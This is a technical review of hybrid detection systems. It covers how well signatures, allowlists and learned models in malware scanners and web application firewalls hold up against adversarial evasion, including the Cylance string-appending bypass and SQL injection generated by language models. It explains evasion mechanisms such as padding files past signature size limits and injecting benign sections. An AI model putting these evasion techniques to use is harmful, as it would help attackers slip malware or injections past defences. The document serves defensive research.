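Section injection got about 39% of the 1,000 malicious files past GBDT-EMBER but about 5% past SLIFER. For padding, the figures were 47% and 6%. The OR inequality guarantees only that the pipeline is no easier to evade than GBDT-EMBER, but this attacker found it much harder. With the retuned thresholds, SLIFER detected slightly more of the attack files, 88% for section injection and 89% for padding.

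Removing the signatures reduced detection of section injection by 15 percentage points, while removing Nebula reduced it by 10. Ponte and colleagues conclude that signatures contributed more to robustness than behaviour analysis. However, this ranking depends on the fail-open policy. If crashes count as alarms, removing the signatures lowers detection by only 4 points, while removing Nebula lowers it by 17. Much of the signatures' value in SLIFER therefore came from catching files that would otherwise have crashed the emulator and passed.

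SLIFER missed 14% of the section-injection files, half of them because the emulator crashed. Emulation failed on about 35% of these files before the attack and 34% afterwards, so the attack did not make crashes more common. It only got files past the earlier components, so those that already crashed the emulator now reached it. An attacker who tried to crash the emulator could presumably get more files through.

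In principle, material that a program never executes should not affect Nebula's score, but the score changed for some files. This was partly because the emulator gave programs a different time or thread number on each run. It also appeared to rename each file after its hash, which changes when material is added. A program that looked up its own file name therefore got a different result, which was included in the record that Nebula scored.

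### Added material that triggers signatures

Twenty of the files that GAMMA altered by section injection triggered signatures that had not matched the originals. One signature matches programs that contain the text "manifest.xml" several times. A normal program contains it once, but GAMMA had copied sections containing it from several programs. Another signature matches traces of AutoIt, a scripting language that malware authors often use, and GAMMA had copied such traces from a harmless program. In a third case, GAMMA had copied malicious code from a supposedly harmless program that was probably malware itself.

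Matches like these make rules most useful under OR, but they account for only part of the signatures' contribution. The 15 points lost without signatures correspond to about 58 files, and new matches could explain at most 20 of them. The others contained patterns that signatures had already matched in the original malware, and these patterns remained because GAMMA adds material without removing any.

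Ponte and colleagues observed both effects again in 2025 when they paired public rules with single static models. They injected 10, 20, 30 or 50 sections from harmless programs. When the sections came from a public software repository, detection fell or stayed about the same at 10 and 20 sections, then rose at 30 and 50. The larger sets happened to include sections from a telemetry program, which reports usage data to its maker, and these sections always triggered a rule about disguised text strings.

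The same rule didn't fire on the telemetry program. The rule's author had written an exception to avoid that false alarm, but the copied fragments didn't meet its conditions. An attacker who had scanned the telemetry program in advance would have found nothing wrong. To foresee the problem, they would have had to break every rule into its conditions and test combinations of them against each program they planned to copy from.

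The 2025 systems resisted GAMMA better than models without rules. Each system applied its rules before its model, but its model was also trained only on files that the rules and an allowlist had left undecided, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the different training.

### Added size that switches signatures off

Some signatures fire only on files below a certain size, because rule authors want to avoid false alarms on large programs. Two malware files evaded signatures they had originally triggered because GAMMA's additions pushed them over the limit, even though the patterns the signatures look for were still there. Those signatures look for a disguised web address, file names typical of ransomware, and code from GandCrab, a ransomware family.

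Suppose a signature in the mail scanner fires on a certain string in any program smaller than 500 KB, and an attacker has a 300 KB program that contains the string. Appending any 200 KB of data stops the signature from firing. If the attacker appends harmless-looking text, the same 200 KB may also bring the classifier's score below its threshold. In that case one change evades both components, and the effort needed to evade the OR combination drops to its lower bound, which is the larger of the efforts needed to evade each component separately.

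Padding switched off the signature match for only two of 469 files. This was accidental, because GAMMA was being used to fool GBDT-EMBER and its settings discouraged large additions. An attacker who had read the rules could exceed their size limit on purpose. The designer can remove the limit, but then has to accept the false alarms it prevented.

### When the attacker has the signatures

The main limit of the SLIFER experiment is that the attacker did not try to evade the rules. GAMMA targeted only GBDT-EMBER, and Ponte and colleagues did not stop it from copying material that would trigger a signature. Their results therefore apply to an attacker who knows one model in the pipeline and ignores the rest.

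OBELISK made it possible to test attackers who knew more. It applies signatures and an allowlist, then a static model like GBDT-EMBER, then Nebula. Ponte and colleagues modified 700 malicious files, 100 of each type, using section injection and padding, with up to 500 queries per file. They varied whether attackers had the signatures and whether they had OBELISK's own static model or had to use a public substitute. They counted a file as evading the system if any version of the attack succeeded.

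In OBELISK's standard version, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when attackers did not have them and about 25% when they did. Whether attackers had the static model made little difference to these shares. Attackers could realistically have the signatures, because antivirus products often store them on the user's computer. Attacks also transferred to the whole system more often when attackers knew more.

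The 25% that remained is close to the estimated 28% of ordinary malware that the signatures catch. This suggests that attackers who knew the signatures avoided triggering new ones but left the original patterns in place. Removing those patterns too would presumably lower the figure. Attackers can do this by packing a program, which compresses or encrypts it so that its original bytes reappear only when it runs, but the attacks on OBELISK did not use packing.

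Keeping the signatures secret protects less than the drop from 75% to 25% implies, because sections copied from Windows 11 system files never triggered any of the 236 signatures. An attacker who copied only from those files would avoid new matches without seeing the signatures.

OBELISK also has faster versions that are not pure OR combinations. The standard version sends a file on to Nebula even if the static model classifies it as harmless. The faster versions pass a file at once if the static model's estimated probability of malware, $s(x)$, is at or below a small threshold $\delta$. With $\delta$ at about 0.037, the version that was fastest to train detected about 96% of ordinary malware with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. However, any attack file that evaded the signatures and brought $s(x)$ down to $\delta$ never reached Nebula. In this version, Nebula was also trained on only 3,373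 behaviour records, compared with 67,611 in the standard version, and it stopped almost none of the attack files that did reach it. The standard version was the most robust under almost every assumption about the attacker, but took at least four seconds per file on average.

In the OBELISK experiment on SLIFER, Ponte and colleagues excluded files that crashed the analysis, so the results don't show the effect of fail-open. They also built the attacks against the early components and then transferred them to the whole system. They did this because emulation takes about eight seconds per file, so 500 queries against the full pipeline would take more than an hour for each file attacked. Attackers willing to wait that long should do at least as well as those in the experiment.

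### Commercial antivirus products

Two studies in 2026 tested modified malware on commercial products, and both found that most of it failed to evade the leading ones. *PhantomCall* adds code that changes which functions in a program call which others. Its 5,029 modified samples evaded three commercial engines 14% to 18% of the time, compared with 15% to 16% for MalGuise, an older attack of the same kind. Neither attack removes or overwrites anything in the original malware, and *PhantomCall* attributes the low rates to the text strings, imported functions and behaviour that the engines could still recognise. This agrees with SLIFER, where many signatures still matched patterns that GAMMA had left in place.

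*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* tested two sets of modified malware on VirusTotal, a service that ran uploaded files through 70 antivirus engines at the time. The two sets evaded the EMBER classifier in 98.4% and 92.2% of the cases where EMBER had detected the original, but most of the ten leading products resisted them. Attack programs trained against EMBER generally did worse against commercial products than programs trained against other models. The study didn't check whether the modified files still worked, so some of the successful evasions may have been useless to an attacker. Engines on VirusTotal may also lack some of the protection that customers get, such as cloud-based analysis of behaviour.

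The results of earlier attacks varied widely. The table shows rates that the attacks' developers reported in 2024 or earlier, as collected in the VirusTotal study and in *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026). The GAMMA figures come from the developers of MalwareTotal, who used GAMMA for comparison.

| Attack | Evasion of research models | Evasion of commercial products |
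|---|---|---|
| AMG | 54% (EMBER) | 2.3% on average |
| GAMMA | 74% (EMBER) | 17% and 15% (two products) |
| MAB-Malware | 74% to 97% | 32% to 48% |
| MERLIN | 80% (EMBER) | 70% (one product) |
| MalwareTotal | 99% (EMBER) | 93% and 99% (two products) |

In every row, at least one commercial product was harder to evade than the research model, but the gap ranges from very large to almost zero. This is partly because AMG, like the attack on SLIFER, was specialised to beat one model. It had learned which changes fool EMBER, but it evaded commercial products less often than a version that made changes at random, which succeeded 11.65% of the time.

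The kind of change an attack makes probably matters too. GAMMA only adds material to a program, and its rates against commercial products are close to those of *PhantomCall*, which does the same. MalwareTotal can also pack the program, which hides the original bytes, and it evaded the same two products that GAMMA mostly failed against. We would expect this if much of the detection came from signatures on the original bytes. However, MalwareTotal can also make many more kinds of change, which may explain its rates as much as packing does.

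A product's resistance could come entirely from its model. The VirusTotal study also tested its attack programs on EMBER2024, a newer version of the classifier trained on files from 2023 and 2024. EMBER2024 contains no signatures, yet all the programs tried against it had relatively low success rates. A commercial product with an equally recent model might resist these attacks just as well with its signatures switched off.

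## Models that learn how much weight each expert rule deserves

An OR combination gives an unreliable signature as much power as a reliable one. A weighted score avoids this by giving each rule its own number of points. The OWASP Core Rule Set works this way. It is a free collection of rules for web application firewalls, which inspect requests to a website before the site processes them. Experts chose the points by hand, and researchers have since tried to learn better ones from data.

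### Scoring in the Core Rule Set

Most of this research concerns SQL injection. Many websites build database queries, written in a language called SQL, from what visitors type into a form. If a site inserts that text without checking it, an attacker can type a fragment of SQL that changes what the query does, for instance by turning the password check into a comment that the database ignores. In *ModSec-AdvLearn*, Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023) used version 4.0.0 of the rule set. They count 319 rules in it, including 62 for SQL injection, each of which looks for a text pattern typical of such attacks.

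A rule adds 5 points if its severity is "critical", 4 for "error", 3 for "warning" and 2 for "notice". According to the OWASP CRS documentation, *Anomaly Scoring*, the firewall blocks a request whose total reaches the threshold, which is 5 by default. One critical rule is enough to block a request, so the critical rules form an OR combination at this setting. Less severe rules can block a request only together, as when a warning and a notice add up to 5 points. Two notices add up to only 4. If the threshold were the sum of all the rules' points, every rule would have to fire, which is an AND combination.

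A higher threshold is more likely to let through attacks that few rules cover. An SQL injection attack can easily collect 15 or 20 points because many rules cover it, while a rare attack that only one rule covers collects 5. OWASP CRS therefore advises operators to go above 5 only temporarily, while they tune out false alarms. Some vendors still use higher values. Cloudflare's *OWASP evaluation example* has a threshold of 25, which takes at least five critical rules to reach. In a small test in *WAPP* (2026), a firewall running the Core Rule Set blocked all five standard attacks at a threshold of 5 and none at a threshold of 100.

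Operators also choose one of four "paranoia levels", each of which includes all the rules of the levels below it. *ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) counts 20 SQL injection rules at level 1, and levels 2, 3 and 4 add 31, 7 and 2 more. (The total of 60 is two fewer than in *ModSec-AdvLearn*.) Higher levels cover more attacks but raise more false alarms. Cloudflare warns that operators who choose level 4 will probably need to disable some of its rules for applications that accept complex input.

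### Why the largest weight matters

Suppose an attack triggers four rules worth 9 points in total and the threshold is 5. If the rules are worth 6, 1, 1 and 1, the attacker only needs to avoid triggering the first one, which leaves 3 points. If they are worth 2.25 each, avoiding one leaves 6.75 points and the firewall still blocks the request. The attacker has to avoid two, which leaves 4.5.

In general, let $S$ be the attack's score, $T$ the threshold and $w_{\max}$ the largest weight among the rules it triggers. Silencing $k$ rules removes at most $k\,w_{\max}$ points, so to get below the threshold the attacker needs

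$$k>\frac{S-T}{w_{\max}}.$$

For a fixed total, $w_{\max}$ is smallest when all the weights are equal, which is the argument for even weighting as a defence.

The argument assumes that all rules are equally easy to silence. If the 6-point rule matches something the attack needs, the uneven weights are better, because an attacker who silences the other three rules still scores 6. With even weights, silencing any two of those three is enough to get through. Even weighting can also raise more false alarms, because it gives noisy rules as much weight as reliable ones. A harmless request that triggers the three minor rules scores 3 with the uneven weights but 6.75 with the even ones.

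### Earlier work on spam

Spam filters learned rule scores long before web firewalls did. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter released in 2001, adds up points from hundreds of hand-written tests and by default marks a message as spam at 5 points. Its developers ran the tests on large collections of spam and legitimate mail, then used a program to find the scores that best separated the two. The program used a genetic algorithm at first and, from version 3.0 in 2004, a perceptron, a simple linear classifier. Both methods fit the scores to the collected mail but don't account for spammers who change their messages in response.

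Biggio, Fumera and Roli studied that problem, using SpamAssassin as the test case in their 2009 work on multiple classifiers. In 2010 they examined whether averaging many linear classifiers, each trained on a random part of the data or of the features, could make a filter more robust by evening out its weights. A classifier trained without the most informative feature has to rely on others, so the average depends less on any single feature. Their results gave the idea some support.

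### Learning the weights from web traffic

*ModSec-Learn* applies learned scores to ModSecurity, an open-source firewall that runs the Core Rule Set. For a request $z$ and $d$ rules, it computes a list of zeros and ones

$$x=\phi(z)\in\{0,1\}^d,$$

where $x_j=1$ if rule $j$ fires. A linear model then computes $f_w(x)=w^\top x+b$ and flags the request if the result is at least zero. The weight $w_j$ takes the place of the rule's severity points, and $-b$ acts as the threshold. An operator can copy the learned weights of a linear model into the existing firewall.

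Scano and colleagues trained models on 20,000 harmless requests and 20,000 SQL injection attacks, then tested them on 5,000 more of each. The harmless requests came from recordings of real traffic. The attacks came from public collections and from SQLmap, a tool that generates them automatically. The researchers set every system's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 1%.

With hand-set points, ModSecurity detected 92.5% of the attacks at paranoia level 1, 75.5% at level 2 and 68.6% at levels 3 and 4. Detection fell because the higher levels turn on more rules, and every rule adds at least 2 points to any harmless request that triggers it, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%. A learned model can give a noisy rule almost no weight, and all the learned models detected about 99% of the attacks at levels 2 to 4. The paper's claimed improvement of more than 45% is relative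 to the hand-set points at level 4. An operator already using level 1, the default, would gain about 7 percentage points in detection.

Learning can also remove rules. One training method penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. It discarded 18 of the 60 rules with no loss of detection. Scano and colleagues had already left out eight rules that never fired on the training data. Removing a rule is risky if it is the only protection against a rare attack. The experiment could not reveal such a loss, because the test attacks came from the same sources as the training attacks.

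### Training against an attacker

Floris and colleagues trained the weights to withstand an attacker as well. They first assume that the attacker can switch up to $\lambda$ rules on or off in each request. Let $y_i$ be $+1$ for an attack and $-1$ for a harmless request, let $\delta_i$ record which rules the attacker switches, and let $\mathcal L$ be the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. Training then solves

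$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_1\le\lambda}\ \sum_i \mathcal L\big(y_i,\,f_w(x_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

The inner maximum is the worst the attacker can do against a given set of weights, and the outer minimum is reached at the weights that make this worst case least bad. Solving the problem directly takes a lot of computation because every change of weights requires new attacks.

A linear model allows a shortcut. Switching rules changes the score by $w^\top\delta$, and the size of this change has a simple limit:

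$$|w^\top\delta|\ \le\ \sum_j |w_j|\,|\delta_j|\ \le\ \max_j|w_j|\,\sum_j|\delta_j|\ \le\ \lambda\,\|w\|_\infty,$$

where $\|w\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute weight. The loss they use, $\max(0,\,1-y f_w(x))$, cannot rise by more than the score changes, so the attacker can add at most $\lambda\|w\|_\infty$ to the loss on each request. The designer can therefore drop the inner problem and penalise the largest weight:

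$$\min_w\ \sum_i \mathcal L\big(y_i,f_w(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\|w\|_\infty.$$

Summing over all the requests multiplies the penalty by a constant, which doesn't matter because the designer tunes $\lambda$ anyway. The new problem is somewhat more cautious than the original, because an attacker could reach the limit only by spending the whole budget on the rule with the largest weight, and each rule can be switched only once. In practice, Floris and colleagues keep every weight between $-t$ and $t$ and tune $t$. They call this model SecSVM.

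This shortcut assumes that each rule can be switched on or off independently, but one edit to an attack may stop several rules from matching, or trigger another by accident. *ModSec-AdvLearn* therefore also trains on actual modified attacks, generated with a program called WAF-A-MoLE. The program rewrites an SQL query without changing its effect, for example by altering letter case, spacing or comments, writing numbers in another notation, or adding a condition that is always true. It tries random rewrites, keeps those that lower the firewall's score and repeats, querying the firewall up to 2,000 times per attack. This requires access to the score, which real firewalls usually hide from outsiders.

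### Detection before and after attack

Floris and colleagues used the *ModSec-Learn* data and a second dataset, which they call the WAF-A-MoLE dataset. Its harmless queries were generated from a restricted SQL grammar and its attacks by security-testing tools. For adversarial training, they modified half of the training attacks in the WAF-A-MoLE dataset and a quarter of those in *ModSec-Learn*. They then ran the WAF-A-MoLE tool separately against every model on 2,000 attacks from each dataset, so they tested each adversarially trained model on attacks built specifically against it.

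The table gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%. All learned models use level 4. The SVM (support vector machine) is an ordinary linear model, trained here with the penalty that removes rules. A random forest is a collection of decision trees.

| System | WAF-A-MoLE data, before attack | After attack | *ModSec-Learn* data, before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default points, best level | 66.8% | 45.9% | 92.8% | 59.5% |
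| Default points, level 4 | 61.0% | 39.1% | 75.7% | 30.9% |
| Learned: SVM | 86.8% | 64.0% | 99.4% | 69.9% |
| Learned: random forest | 87.0% | 64.3% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| Learned: SecSVM | 82.6% | 58.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| Adversarially trained: SVM | 85.3% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| Adversarially trained: random forest | 87.2% | 84.9% | 99.7% | 95.1% |
| Adversarially trained: SecSVM | 84.2% | 81.8% | 99.7% | 98.4% |

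Learning the weights helped even without considering attacks. The SVM's detection rate fell by 23 percentage points under attack on one dataset and 30 on the other, but it still detected more attacks than the default weights did. Adversarial training reduced those losses to about 3 and 6 points, and lowered detection of unmodified attacks by at most 1.5 points. The paper's headline 85% gain in robustness is the relative increase from the best default result under attack on the WAF-A-MoLE data, 45.9%, to the hardened random forest's 84.9%, a gain of 39 percentage points. On the *ModSec-Learn* data, the gain from the best default result to the best hardened model is also 39 points.

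Spreading weight evenly across the rules worked very well on one dataset and poorly on the other. On the *ModSec-Learn* data, SecSVM detected 98.3% of modified attacks, although its training data contained none. On the WAF-A-MoLE data, it detected 58.7%, less than the ordinary SVM. With only the level 1 and 2 rules, however, it detected 76.7%, compared with 59.9% for the SVM. Adding the few rules of levels 3 and 4 raised SecSVM's detection of unmodified attacks by about 2 points but lowered its detection of modified ones by 18. Floris and colleagues suggest that the model relied on patterns that WAF-A-MoLE could remove.

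In a learned score, adding a rule changes the weights of all the others, and a new rule that separates the training data well can reduce the weight of one that is harder to keep from firing. This could not happen in an OR combination with fixed thresholds.

Removing rules did less damage than one might expect from the argument for even weights. On the WAF-A-MoLE data, the SVM that used 37 of the 62 rules had a detection rate of 64.0% under attack, compared with 63.0% for a version that used 50 rules.

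### Which rules the hardened model relies on

To explain the improvement, Floris and colleagues compared how often each rule fired on the original attacks and on the modified ones. More than a third of the rules fired less often after modification, because WAF-A-MoLE had found changes that avoided triggering them. Others fired equally often, and some fired only on the modified attacks, as a side effect of the rewriting, much as GAMMA's copied sections triggered new signatures in SLIFER.

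The ordinary SVM had placed most of its positive weight on the rules that WAF-A-MoLE can stop from firing. These rules are good indicators of unmodified attacks, and the training data didn't show that they were easy to avoid. The hardened SVM spread its weight over more rules and gave more of it to those that the rewriting did not affect or caused to fire. Unlike equal weighting, this takes into account how hard each rule is to avoid.

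The weight on rules triggered by side effects may not protect against other attackers, because someone who rewrites queries by hand or with a different program might not leave the same traces. WAF-A-MoLE produced both the training attacks and the test attacks. It ran a new search against each hardened model, but always with the same seven kinds of rewriting. The experiment therefore shows robustness only to those seven kinds, and the figures for a new kind could be much lower.

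Some rules get negative weights, so triggering them makes a request look more harmless. The hardened SVM gave negative weights to some of the rules that WAF-A-MoLE can influence, and Floris and colleagues think this allowed some of the attacks that still succeeded. With hand-set points, which are all positive, triggering another rule can never help an attacker.

### Attacks that no rule matches

This design is limited because the model receives only the list of rules that fired. If an attack and a harmless request trigger exactly the same rules, $\phi(z)$ is the same for both, and no choice of weights can separate them. In particular, the model cannot block an attack that triggers no rule without also blocking all ordinary traffic that triggers none.

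With only the level 1 rules, the learned models in *ModSec-Learn* detected 92.5% of attacks, the same as the hand-set points. On the WAF-A-MoLE data, none of the learned models exceeded about 87% before any attack, even with all 62 rules. The similar ceilings across different models suggest that the features lack the information needed to do better.

The problem may be worse for attacks other than SQL injection, which the rule set covers unusually well. *WAPP* tested the Core Rule Set at its default threshold against 11 variants of known attacks. The rules stopped all five SQL injection variants, but missed all three that inject scripts into web pages and two of the three that reach for files outside the permitted folders. A second layer, which had learned what normal input to each form field looks like, blocked all five missed variants on both fields tested. But those fields accept only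 simple search terms or numbers, and 11 variants are too few to estimate a detection rate.

A model can also take the request itself as input. *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (2026) tests a detector built on DistilBERT, a small language model. The detector caught 99.7% of 2,291 malicious queries, and the same share after changes to letter case or spacing. Inserting comments in the middle of a query reduced this to 96.4%. This test applied the same fixed rewrites to every query, so it is much weaker than WAF-A-MoLE's search against each model.

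Models that read text can do far worse when attacks are more varied. In *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026) tested seven generators of SQL injection attacks, six of which use language models, against two learned firewalls, two commercial ones, and two open-source engines (ModSecurity and Coraza) that run the Core Rule Set. They then gave two of the generators 11 published attack strings as starting points, or seeds. The table shows the share of attacks that got through, first as a range across the seven generators and then for RefleXQLi, the seeded generator with the higher overall bypass rate.

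| Firewall | Passed, seven generators | Passed, RefleXQLi with seeds |
|---|---|---|
| WAF-Brain (learned) | 38% to 92% | 82% |
| CNN-WAF (learned) | 51% to 80% | 67% |
| ModSecurity, level 1 | 0% to 16% | 50% |
| ModSecurity, levels 2 and 3 | 0% to 0.3% | 0% |
| Coraza, level 1 | 0% to 15% | 0.02% |
| Coraza, levels 2 and 3 | 0% to 2% | 0% |
| Cloudflare | 7% to 50% | 46% |
| AWS | 0% to 33% | 51% |

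The rules held up much better than the two learned firewalls, though Karakoc and Yilmaz note that both firewalls are research prototypes trained on public data, so commercial models may do better. One generator, which bases its attacks on a library of known techniques, got 92% of them past WAF-Brain but at most 0.3% past any of the rule configurations. Experts wrote those rules with the same techniques in mind. The generator succeeded against one kind of detector and failed against the other, which is a reason to give a model both the text and the rule matches.

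Several things make the rules look stronger or weaker than they are. Karakoc and Yilmaz report no false-alarm rates, and the *ModSec-Learn* results suggest that levels 2 and 3 at the default threshold would block more than 1% of harmless requests. But many of the attacks that passed would have done nothing. Depending on the generator, only 21% to 64% of the unseeded output ran successfully on a test database. Of the 813 attacks that one generator got past ModSecurity at level 1, 11% were malformed and 29% were trivial conditions that posed no real threat. The language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well write better attacks.

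At level 1, the seeded attacks got past ModSecurity half the time but almost never got past Coraza, although both engines ran version 4.8.0 of the same rules. The difference must come from the engines or their settings, such as how each engine decodes a request before matching it against the rules. A model that learns weights from one engine's rule matches may need retraining for the other.

This comparison included no systems that learned weights for the rules, so it doesn't show how *ModSec-AdvLearn* would perform against attacks written by language models.

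### YARA rules as features

Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Living off the Analyst*, built a detector that combines features from expert rules with other features. They collected YARA rules from 22 public repositories and broke them into 19,627 strings and byte patterns, which they call sub-signatures. They turned each sub-signature into a 0/1 feature, as in *ModSec-Learn*. They discarded the logic that joins the patterns, such as "two of these and three of those", because a complete rule matches too few files to be useful in training.

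Almost all of the sub-signatures were poor indicators individually, with accuracies between 40% and 65% on data where guessing would give 50%. Most were only slightly above 50%. But a model that combined them and used no other features reached 95% accuracy on EMBER's 200,000 test files, compared with 96.6% for a model using EMBER's own 2,381 features. A model using both sets of features did better than either alone, and about 300 sub-signatures gave nearly all the benefit. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the relative improvement was 1.8%.

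Decision trees made better use of the sub-signatures than a linear model did, probably because trees can learn which patterns matter together and so recover some of the discarded logic. But they learn that logic from the training files, so they may not recover an exception that a rule's author added to avoid a rare false alarm.

Gupta and colleagues did not test any attacks. Their design addresses the objection about unmatched attacks, because the model still has EMBER's features when no pattern matches. But it loses the protection of an OR combination, where any signature match flags the file. Here a match is only one piece of evidence, so an attacker who lowers the score enough through EMBER's features can evade the detector with the pattern still in the file. Some sub-signatures also occur in harmless programs, so a model may treat them as signs that a file is harmless, and an attacker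 could add them to malware.

One remedy is to let a model use features only as evidence of malware, never of harmlessness. Adding material to a file then cannot lower its score, which would stop an attack like GAMMA. Gupta and colleagues point to earlier malware detectors that work this way, and to later ones that relaxed the restriction to gain accuracy. Expert rules suit the restriction well because experts wrote most of them to recognise malware. The restriction does not stop an attacker who removes the patterns that the rules match.

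## Allowlists, exceptions and filters that can cancel an alarm

Once an override clears an input, the input passes no matter how many other components flagged it, whereas a learned score weighs the evidence. The mail scanner's allowlist is an override, and so is a language model that reads a security monitor's alerts and closes the ones that look harmless.

### What an override adds

Let $D$ be the set of harmful, still-working inputs that the detectors miss, and let $A_1,\dots,A_m$ be the sets of harmful inputs that each of $m$ overrides would clear. The system passes

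$$E=D\cup A_1\cup\dots\cup A_m.$$

Adding an override can enlarge the set of inputs that raise no alarm, but can never shrink it. This is in effect an AND combination, because the system raises an alarm only if a detector fires and no override applies.

Operators accept this because overrides reduce false alarms. Suppose the detectors flag a share $d$ of malicious inputs and $f$ of harmless ones, and the override cancels a share $u$ of the correct alarms and $v$ of the false ones. The system's detection rate is then $d(1-u)$, and its false-alarm rate is $f(1-v)$. For example, if an override in the mail scanner cancels 95% of the false alarms and 2% of the correct ones, then at a threshold of 0.7 it leaves about 941 of the classifier's 960 detections and 50 of its 1,000 false alarms. With no override, a threshold of 0.9 gives 900 detections and 100 false alarms, which is worse on both counts.

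So an override can raise the detection rate on ordinary malware if the operator lowers the threshold, using the room left by the false alarms it removes. But the 2% applies only to files that nobody designed to trigger the override. An attacker who learns to produce files in $A_i$ can evade detection with all of them, at any threshold.

### Exceptions that an attacker can and cannot forge

How much an override costs in security depends mostly on how hard it is for an attacker to get a harmful input into $A_i$.

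An exception for an exact cryptographic hash is the safest kind. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to build a malicious file with the same hash as a given harmless one. The exception therefore adds nothing to $E$ unless the listed file can itself do harm, as a remote-administration tool can when an attacker uses it. Older functions such as MD5 are not safe for this purpose, because an attacker who prepares both files can give a harmless and a malicious one the same hash, then get the harmless one onto the list.

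An allowlist of hashes needs a new entry for every new version of a program. An exception based on a publisher's digital signature avoids this because it covers everything the publisher signs. An attacker can't forge the signature without the publisher's private key, but can steal the key or insert malicious code into a program before the publisher signs it.

Other exceptions depend on resemblance. A file name or a sender's displayed name costs an attacker nothing to copy. A more elaborate version computes a list of features $\psi(x)$ and clears any file close enough to a known harmless program with features $c$:

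$$\lVert\psi(x)-c\rVert\le r.$$

Every malicious file within distance $r$ of $c$ passes. How hard it is to make such a file depends on which features are used to compute the distance and whether the attacker can change them without breaking the file. An antivirus product sold in 2019 had an exception list of this kind, and the list helped researchers defeat the product, though not in the obvious way.

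### The Cylance bypass of 2019

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at the Australian security firm reverse-engineered CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that BlackBerry Cylance marketed as AI-based. The product extracted about 7,000 features from each Windows program, and a neural network used them to compute a score, which the product displayed on a scale from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless).

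A separate mechanism could then override the score. It held a few dozen reference points called centroids, each representing a family of programs. If a file was close enough to a centroid, the centroid's label, harmless or malicious, replaced the network's classification. The researchers guessed that the company had found errors in the main model and added the mechanism as a quick fix.

The researchers first considered making malware resemble a program on the exception list of harmless programs. They dropped the idea because the distance between two programs depended on thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change. Their attack therefore did not use the exception list, but nobody showed that the list was secure.

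Each centroid had a name, and one of them, the name of an online game, gave the researchers a clue. They reasoned that if the company had once made an exception for this game and later retrained the network to classify it correctly, the network might have learned to treat text from the game as a sign that a file was harmless. They had already found that the product checked every text string in a file against a large table, and that each match changed the features. Strings are also among the easiest things to add to a program.

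They bought the game, which they later identified as Rocket League, and appended the text from its main program to a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool. The score rose from −852 to 999. The part of the text that matched the product's table, about 60 KB, was enough. In a later update, they reported that many other games worked just as well. The exception for one game therefore can't fully explain the network's bias, even if that exception is how they found the bias.

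Reported success rates differ. Skylight Cyber reported success with all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019, and with 88.54% of 384 other malicious files when it appended the text several times. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives "over 83%" for the same number of files, which may be the result before the repeated appending. The CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability note *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives approximately 85%, along with 50% from the company's own tests, but doesn't identify the files the company used. According to the note, the attacker's effort would be low in either case.

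BlackBerry Cylance (2019) objected to the word "universal" and said that the technique bypassed one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The objection is partly fair, since even Skylight Cyber's best result left more than a tenth of the files detected. But the researchers had also run modified files on machines protected by the product, and none of its other components stopped them.

The company released a fix on 21 July, three days after Skylight Cyber had published its findings without advance warning. The fix had three parts:

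- checks in the parser, the program that extracts the features, to detect tampering;
- changes to the model so that it notices when a few features carry too much weight;
- removal of the features that were easiest to manipulate.

In September, BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that the testing firm SE Labs had tried the same technique and some others at the company's request, and that the updated product detected every modified file. The announcement doesn't give the number of files. The same month, Skylight Cyber said the bypass still worked on the home edition, and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

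The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop these particular strings and make similar attacks harder to find, but doubted that it would prevent them. Attacks on image classifiers suggested that the remaining features still left plenty of room for tampering. It advised developers of security products to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and Skylight Cyber also called for a hybrid approach. Signatures would have helped here, because appending text leaves the original patterns in the file, as it did in the attack on SLIFER. But they would have to be joined to the network by OR, so that the network could not cancel a signature match on a file scoring 999.

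Signatures alone would not have been enough either. According to Skylight Cyber, Cylance outperformed more than half of the competing products just by detecting a copy of Mimikatz with one changed byte.

### Language models that dismiss warnings about code

The component that can cancel an alarm is now often a language model. One common use is to filter the output of static analysers, which check a program's code for possible bugs without running it. Developers of these tools usually prefer a false warning to a missed bug, so people have to sort through the results.

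Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, measured how common false warnings were at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Their dataset holds 433 warnings from its advertising software, of which 328 were false. If the cases they had to discard for lack of context are included, more than 90% of warnings were false. A reviewer spends about 10 minutes on each warning, and a second reviewer checks those the first calls false.

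The best method tested gives a language model the conditions under which the program could reach the suspected bug and asks the model whether they can all hold at once. With Claude Opus 4, it removed 94% of the false warnings and kept 88% of the real bugs. On this dataset, that would cut review time from about 127 hours to about 22, but it would also discard about 13 of the 105 real bugs before anyone looked at them. With GPT-4o, the method removed 98% of the false warnings but lost a quarter of the real bugs.

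Du and colleagues suggest letting the model replace one round of human review. This is more cautious than letting it make the final decision, but they did not measure how many bugs the remaining reviewer would catch that the model had missed.

Accuracy is a poor measure of such a filter. One older learned detector in the comparison reached 76% accuracy by labeling every warning a false alarm, so it missed every real bug.

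Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, argue that language models should not be allowed to dismiss warnings. A single run of the program that triggers a bug is enough to confirm it, but dismissing a warning requires ruling out every such run, which a plausible explanation cannot do.

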